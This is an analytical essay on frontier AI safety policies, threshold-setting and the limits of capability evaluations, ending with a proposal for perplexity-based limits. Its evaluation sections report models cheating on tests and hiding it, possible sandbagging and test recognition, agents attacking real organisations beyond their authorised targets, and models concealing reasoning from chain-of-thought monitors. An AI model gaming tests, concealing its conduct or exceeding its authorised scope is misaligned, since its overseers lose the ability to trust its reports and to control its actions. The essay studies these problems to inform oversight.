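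OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at its High level, and during development as well for models at its Critical level. It can still release a model at either level once it thinks it has reduced the risk enough.

Anthropic's cyber tiers aren't among the thresholds in its best-known safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Those thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them.

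### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's policy sets a numerical limit for only one danger, automated research. The limit is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as the company would otherwise expect in two. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, together they improve AI training ninefold, and doubling the pace would make that 81-fold. The limit is reached only if it is also plausible that AI accounts for much of the gain and further acceleration seems likely.

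By late 2026 the measurements were close to the limit. METR spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic and estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, was too wide to establish whether Anthropic was above or below the limit of 2. Anthropic's own estimate for Mythos 5.2 was 1.88. When it recalculated the figure 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher.

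People who had seen much of the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

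Anthropic then appeared to take both positions within two days. On 9 November it published a system card for Mythos 5.2, in which it placed the model below the threshold but called that assessment uncertain. On 10 November it amended its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, to say that the company had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, and the prospectus refers to future models. As Zinner points out, a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research has happened, so a company that waited for proof would act late.

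Outsiders can't check those expectations, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors. That may well be a good reason, but the redactions leave readers with too little evidence to tell whether the company applied its numerical limit correctly.

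At this threshold Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development, run ambitious security projects and publish reports for outside review. It must delay work only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model. On 30 November it nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also moved the start of its next major training run from November to January, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard of safety. He presented it as the company's own choice, and another company in the same position could have carried on.

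### Scoring the frameworks

SaferAI has tried to measure how much these documents commit companies to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the paper gives a score, quotations, the reasons for the score and a suggested improvement.

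Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall, with 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. Companies can copy committees and audits from older industries, but those industries have no tested way of calculating the risk from AI.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a condition an outsider could check. Anthropic, for example, promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

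Stelling and colleagues found the same vagueness in companies' promises. Many use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and leave unclear who has the final say. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Several measure their risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry. Suppose five companies each release a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. The total chance is about 4.9%. Any one company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would lower the total only to about 3.9%, but if all five accept that argument, none will withdraw and the total will stay at about 4.9%.

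The researchers scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and focused more on whether a commitment existed than on how good it was. Siméon Campos, a co-author, also led the work that produced the ideal framework behind the criteria, so the percentages measure how closely companies match SaferAI's view of good practice. A low score doesn't mean that a company's models are dangerous. The study predates Anthropic's third policy, which would probably gain points for its regular risk reports and lose some for its weaker promise to pause.

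### The developers' case for discretion

Anthropic has the most detailed public record of trying fixed rules and giving them up. Its first policy, in 2023, required tests every three months. According to Anthropic (2026), the company once finished three days late because its staff were improving the tests, and it later extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It had also promised that its tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous, but it couldn't reliably predict how large that safety margin was. These failures were small, but they show that a precise rule can make people spend their time on the wrong thing.

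The larger change came in February 2026 with version 3.0. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

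Anthropic has also replaced fixed lists of future safeguards with arguments that a developer must make. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) has eight main claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that some unknown kinds are "very unlikely". The argument resembles a safety case, and critics can challenge each claim separately. But most of the likelihoods are given in words, not numbers. After the summer's hacking incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and readers can't tell whether that means twice the risk or a hundred times.

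GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, was cautiously positive about the change. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it argues that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments on paper that a company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right, because a promise that nobody expects a company to keep gives no protection, but withdrawing it leaves competitors with one less standard to match.

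Companies have a much stronger case for discretion over tests than over limits. Tests go out of date as models improve, so a company needs to be able to replace them. The amount of harm society should accept doesn't change because a new model comes out, and a company could keep that limit fixed while changing everything else. Anthropic itself says the best solution would be for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate, ideally under standards that countries have harmonised.

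### Process and limits in public instruments

Developers can use the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must define measurable tiers for each danger, based on what a model can do.

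The companies set those tiers themselves. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, which is useful because the company has to say in advance what would be worse. If the model reaches the top tier, the company has to add another above it. Signatories must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and hold back the model if it isn't, but they decide what counts as acceptable. A regulator can check that a company has a limit and keeps to it, which is more than a voluntary framework offers, but two companies can comply with very different limits.

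NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and applies to all kinds of AI. It divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and explicitly leaves organisations to decide how much risk to tolerate. The standards bodies ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) take a similar approach. ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO's general risk guidelines to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and an auditor can certify that the organisation meets them.

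In the town with the leaking solvent, such a certificate would confirm that the water company had a testing schedule, trained its staff and investigated mistakes. The certificate would be useful, because careless organisations miss problems. But the company could earn it without anyone having decided how much solvent is safe to drink.

| Instrument | Harms | Measurement | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
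| Anthropic's policy | Names a few catastrophic threats | Company chooses the tests | Abilities in words, with a number for research speed | Safeguards and published arguments, with a required delay only in some competitive situations |
| OpenAI's framework | Names three categories | Company chooses the tests | Abilities, mostly in words | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
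| Google DeepMind's framework | Names five categories | Company chooses the tests | Abilities and expected harm, in words | Safeguards, with conditions for halting |
| EU Code of Practice | Names four dangers | Company defines measurable tiers | Company sets its own test of acceptability | More safeguards, or no release |
| NIST framework | Covers AI risks in general | Recommends measuring, without fixed tests | None | Organisation decides |
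| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation identifies them | Organisation chooses the method | None | Correct failures in the management process |

The three companies and the EU agree most on harms. They all name biological weapons and cyberattacks, though none of them gives much attention to slow damage such as concentrated power. They mostly agree that someone should test a model's abilities, and they leave the choice of test to the developer. They have no common limit. They agree that the general response is to add safeguards, but not on when a company must stop. The EU Code comes closest to covering all four levels, by requiring each company to fill in the most difficult parts.

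### Who writes the criteria?

OpenAI wants to close some of these gaps through shared standards. In June 2026 it announced that it had helped found the Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open software projects. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards and existing frameworks into practical criteria for assessing AI, so that outside assessors can check whether a company meets them. OpenAI also wants assessors to disclose which system they tested, which tools it could use, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they had, and how they checked their results.

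If two laboratories reported these details in the same form, a reader could tell whether a difference in scores came from the models or from the tests. However, the post does not propose a maximum level of risk.

OpenAI also has a place in many of the bodies that write standards. It takes part in the ISO/IEC committee on AI and in a consortium that NIST leads, and it helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Developers are worth including because they know how their systems work and can warn a committee that a proposed test is useless. But a company that helps write the criteria for its own products has a reason to prefer ones it will pass. Even when acting in good faith, its staff will naturally propose the tests they already run and the safeguards they already have, so the criteria may omit dangers they have never measured.

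In early February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for automated research. The lower one covered AI that could fully automate the work of entry-level researchers, and Anthropic said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the current version has only a higher threshold. The timing could suggest that Anthropic removed a limit just before reaching it. But the company had already begun publishing sabotage risk reports for its strongest models because it no longer trusted its ability to rule the lower threshold out. In November it also declared that it had met the higher threshold, which it would have been unlikely to do if its only aim were to stay below it.

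Some companies now keep separate documents for regulators. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations alongside its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, who calls Anthropic's compliance framework the weaker of the two and says it contains nothing binding on the use of models inside the company. Separate documents can be a sensible way to handle different legal definitions, but they also let a company put its more ambitious promises in the document that regulators are less likely to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, so promising less in that framework reduces the company's legal risk.

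Developers could stay on standards committees without also deciding what risk is acceptable. In his November essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and for regulators who could block a model's release, or even its training, if they judged the risk unacceptable. That would take the final decision away from companies like his. The regulators would still need to define "unacceptable", and they would probably start from the frameworks the companies have already written.

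## Can current tests measure danger well enough?

A regulator with the power to block an AI model would still need tests to tell which models are too dangerous. Current tests can show that one model is more capable than another, or that a model can complete certain kinds of tasks. They can't show how much harm a model is likely to cause, and they provide only weak evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability.

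### From a score to a claim about danger

METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for writing software, would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes. Partly for this reason, METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. The judgment covered two dangers: AI that automates AI research, and AI that copies itself and operates beyond human control.

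A coding score doesn't measure either danger directly, so using it to judge danger requires several assumptions. The test tasks must resemble what a person or an AI system would have to do to cause the harm. The model must show its full ability in the test and behave as it would in ordinary use, and the scoring must count only real successes. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the score may still be useful, but it supports a weaker claim about danger.

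### Biology questions and laboratory work

The best AI models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which suggests that they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners in a physical laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used in research. Four people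 with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

Someone who isn't worried about AI and biology can fairly cite this result. Models that beat experts on written tests gave novices no measurable advantage on the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

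Worried people can cite the same trial. Participants with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. They turned to this analysis only after few people had finished the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

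The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For the three core tasks together, their pooled analysis estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% succeed without AI, that range implies that between 4.5% and 15.5% would succeed with it. Someone building a risk model could therefore assume a small drop or more than a doubling without contradicting the data.

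The result also comes from mid-2025 models, such as Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. But participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and those steps would make a real attempt harder. Evidence on newer models is more limited. For example, Anthropic's small exercise with Mythos 5.2 relied on participants' opinions and graders' estimates.

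Tests of coding and research have a similar weakness. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that most test tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while real work often involves other people and unclear goals. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cautions that such tests may not reflect how far AI has automated AI research. It proposes tracking other signs, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

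### How much ability a test draws out

A model may fail a task because of the software around it, which developers call a harness. The harness gives the model its instructions and tools and controls what information the model keeps from one step to the next.

Results on the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test show how much the choice of harness can matter. The test consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

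The lower score comes from the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every company's models. It lets Astra carry forward only the notes it selects. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense a long history to make it fit. Astra scored 96.7% with those features, even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company switched on those features, according to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its claim.

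The 62.7% figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do when it is set up well. Many news outlets mistakenly compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage did this. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. Even this comparison may not be perfectly fair, because a model trained to rely on its stored reasoning loses more when the harness discards it.

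Tests of hacking have the same problem as tests that use puzzle games. A criminal can pick the harness that works best and may spend more than the testers did. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest amount tested, so the score was a lower bound on what the model could do.

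OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $100, a success costs $5,000 on average. That would be cheap for a gang that expects a large ransom, even though the success rate is only 2%.

### When the score depends on cheating

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR estimates how long people take to complete various software tasks, then has an AI model attempt the same tasks. Models tend to succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form,

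*P*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

where *P*(*t*) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours, *b* sets how quickly that chance falls, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model has an even chance of success.

Suppose *h* is 10 hours and *b* is 1. The model would complete about 91% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks, and it would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of 2.5 hours or less. A ten-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can be trusted with ten-hour tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the hours refer to how long a person would take, not how long the model can run.

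In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its draft submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

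Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the second interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far beyond what the tasks can measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the longest take a person about a day.

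Test results can be uncertain even without cheating. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to tell where the model's ability ended.

The best way to score cheating depends partly on the danger being assessed. Someone worried about automated research should count it as failure, because a faked result isn't useful research. Cheating should matter more to someone worried about hacking, since getting past the test's restrictions is a relevant skill, though it doesn't show that the model can do 270 hours of honest programming. METR doesn't consider any of its three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI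 had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it relies on less independent evidence than METR's test was meant to provide.

Testers also have to catch cheating before they can decide how to score it. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after people reviewed the successful attempts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat in its hacking tests. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

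Asking the models about their cheating was unreliable, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning was too, since they often cheated without mentioning it there. AISI's staff therefore read the records of all the capability tests it publishes. To the best of their knowledge, no cheating has inflated those results. That is reassuring, but nobody knows how much cheating the reviewers missed, and reading the records takes time that testers may not have before a model's release.

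### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being tested. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model would sabotage its users' work. Her test catches 80% of models that would do so and never flags a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is a saboteur falls to about 2%. But if saboteurs can recognise the test and behave well during it, they will pass as reliably as safe models do, and the chance after a pass will still be 10%.

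A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, looked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the test, the model understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. Its scores were still at least 99.6%. However, OpenAI's playbook reports that Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test. These signs appeared in 52% of the sandbagging samples and in none of the comparison samples.

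GPT-5.5 may have answered correctly because it doesn't sandbag, or because it had worked out that researchers were testing for sandbagging. The 52% figure doesn't show that the model would act differently in real use. But the model could have suspected a test more often than that, because a model can have a suspicion without writing it down.

For a similar reason, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but OpenAI noticed and told METR, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. Testing a finished model can't show whether it has improved or just hides its behaviour better, so developers get little credit for fixing a problem, which can seem unfair. METR argues that outsiders would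 need deep access to a company's internal systems to check.

### Better reports, deeper access and real incidents

OpenAI's playbook asks testers to state what kind of claim their test supports. They might be testing how much a model can do with the best available setup, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models under equal conditions. They should also explain how they checked for problems such as cheating, refusals, broken tasks and answers the model had already seen.

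Reports like this would make Astra's two scores harder to confuse. But OpenAI doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, where it matters most whether a model detects that it is being tested.

Outside testers need access and the freedom to publish what they find. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warns readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

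Companies could embed outside evaluators among their staff to examine training and internal incidents as they happen. But access wouldn't be enough, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment show. The evaluators would also need a right to publish unwelcome conclusions, and the company shouldn't be able to remove them for doing so.

Incidents can show how models behave in situations testers didn't plan. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's report on one of its own hacking tests. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI found.

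That is about 8% of the runs, but we can't use it to estimate how often AI agents attack strangers in ordinary use. AISI ran several models on a single hacking challenge, and most people use AI for other things. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, researchers would need to know how many times people had used the agents as well as how many incidents occurred, since ten incidents would be alarming in a thousand uses but might not be in a billion.

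Developers can also turn an incident into a new test. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. That would be a large improvement if it carries over to real use. But Astra may have recognised the test, and a score of zero doesn't rule out rare failures. If OpenAI ran 100 cases, a model that oversteps 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never doing so in the test.

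OpenAI also built both the model and the test. Gasser (2026) argues that this is a general weakness of AI oversight, because the same commercial pressures shape the models and the measurements. Independent tests would reduce the problem, though outside testers who depend on companies for access face some of the same pressures.

*Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to evaluate the safety of advanced AI. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's summary, existing tools can't show whether AI is escaping human control, but better ones offer a realistic way to restrain both AI and the companies that own it. Osborne adds in *Maike Osborne* that the evidence is "thin and poorly calibrated", so it rarely settles disputes about what today's models can do. Better measurement would probably settle many of those disputes, but restraining a company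 would also require someone to set and enforce a limit.

### Claims that a test can support

Comparisons between models have the best support. If two models attempt the same tasks with the same harness, budget and scoring rule, some errors will affect both in similar ways. A regulator could use the result to decide which model needs a closer look, even without knowing whether the older model was safe. However, comparisons stop working near the top of a scale. Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so the test can hardly distinguish it from a stronger model.

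Tests can also establish a lower bound on ability. If a model completes a hacking task without cheating, it can do that task under at least those conditions. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with a better harness or a larger budget. It is therefore much easier to show that a model has crossed a capability threshold than to show that it is still below one. Developers could allow for this with a safety margin, though Anthropic couldn't reliably predict how large its own margin would be.

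No current test measures risk by itself, because risk also depends on attackers and safeguards. Tests can still narrow some of the estimates in a risk model. For example, Hong and colleagues' results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models made novices ten times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task, so a risk model that assumed this would need changing. But their trial ended in August 2025, and they published the results in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Developers had already replaced the tested models by the time regulators could read the best available evidence about them.

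## Could one common measurement set a limit on AI development?

A single number that every company could report before release is appealing because good tests of dangerous abilities can take months and go out of date with each new model. A regulator could use the number to compare two developers without deciding whose biology test was better, and to see how close each one was to a limit. Lawmakers already use one such number, the computing power used to train a model. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another, which measures how well a model predicts text.

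### Training compute

AI researchers call this computing power "compute" and count it in operations, which are individual calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The threshold for frontier models in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. These thresholds determine who must follow the rules but don't cap compute, so a developer can pass either one and keep going.

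Compute is easy to estimate, even before training starts. A company with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the EU's threshold in about 29 days and California's in about 290. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed that an international authority inspect any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, and suggested that tracking compute and energy use would help make this workable.

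Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations, which weakens a fixed threshold. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, putting it under both thresholds while leaving it just as useful to an attacker. Lawmakers could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would need to know how quickly training was becoming more efficient, and companies usually keep that secret.

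A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that more efficient use of compute appears to explain a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Tenobrus isn't sure that perplexity is the right basis for a limit, but he thinks it is much better than compute alone.

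### What log-perplexity measures

A language model handles text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

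where *n* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token after seeing the ones before it. Perplexity itself is *e* raised to the power *L*. Lower values mean better predictions. A correct token to which the model gave a 90% chance adds only 0.11 to the sum, one at 50% adds 0.69, and one at 1% adds 4.6.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, which this number tracks. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict an enormous body of data. They then use further training, instructions and tools to bring out what it can do. He describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space.

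OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its internal code that it had kept out of their training data. The log-perplexities and abilities in the table come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), which both describe the post. The middle column converts each log-perplexity into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

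| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | "Transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

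OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. The Free Press Journal reports that after OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76 on the scale, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki concedes that it wasn't obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He also doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.7, and says OpenAI may not be testing for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on the scale.

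This is thin evidence for any particular limit. It comes from one company, which matched abilities to measured values after the fact, and the upgraded mathematics model may have differed from the old one in more than its pretraining. But it is a reason to examine any model that predicts text much better than earlier ones, because the abilities of such models have surprised OpenAI before.

### What Pachocki wants companies to agree on

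Pachocki wants developers to share norms for evaluating models in the 0.68–0.7 window, and to have people try to break each model's safety case by the time anyone first uses the model. He also wants "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a "concrete milestone".

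His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In *An Alien Mind*, published in September, Pachocki (2026) explained why OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, and a model under supervision may learn to hide its thoughts. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and as pretraining improves, they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

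That last problem is the best argument for using perplexity. A monitor can read at least part of the reasoning a model writes down, but not what it works out silently, and better pretraining lets a model do more silently. A limit on pretraining would therefore hold back the abilities that are hardest to monitor. Pachocki thinks the need for a limit is urgent because AI could help produce an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that monitoring would keep up.

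OpenAI's chief scientist didn't say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. His proposal also doesn't specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

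On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, added a few details in *People must remain in control of the future*. The post calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and says that, alongside other evaluations, it offers the most promising basis for shared thresholds. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. The post gives no number and names no verifier, and it acknowledges that people applying the standards will have to use some judgement.

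The lack of an agreed milestone for resuming development may be a bigger obstacle than the lack of an agreed number. If companies agreed to stop at 0.70 but had no agreed test of monitoring, the first company to reach 0.70 could declare its own monitors good enough and continue. If they required strong proof of safety instead, they might never restart. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on an article about the proposal, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or is likely to find out soon.

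### The same text, split into different tokens

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, the article Stein-Perlman was commenting on, David Manheim (2026) objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total log loss of 200. That total depends only on the probability a model gives to the whole text. Log-perplexity divides the total by the number of tokens, so it differs between the models if they split the text into different numbers of tokens.

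| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total log loss | 200 | 200 |
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 333 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Loss per byte, if the text has 1,000 bytes | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the limit were 0.70 per token, model B's developer would have to stop and model A's could continue, even though both models predict the text equally well. According to Manheim, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A simple limit per token would therefore make Anthropic look much closer to the limit than it is.

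Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that the company hadn't made a specific proposal and that the adjustment wasn't hard. They are right that the adjustment is easy, since dividing by bytes, as in the last row, removes the difference. Manheim still objects on grounds of fairness, because he thinks a company that sincerely wants a common rule shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs changing.

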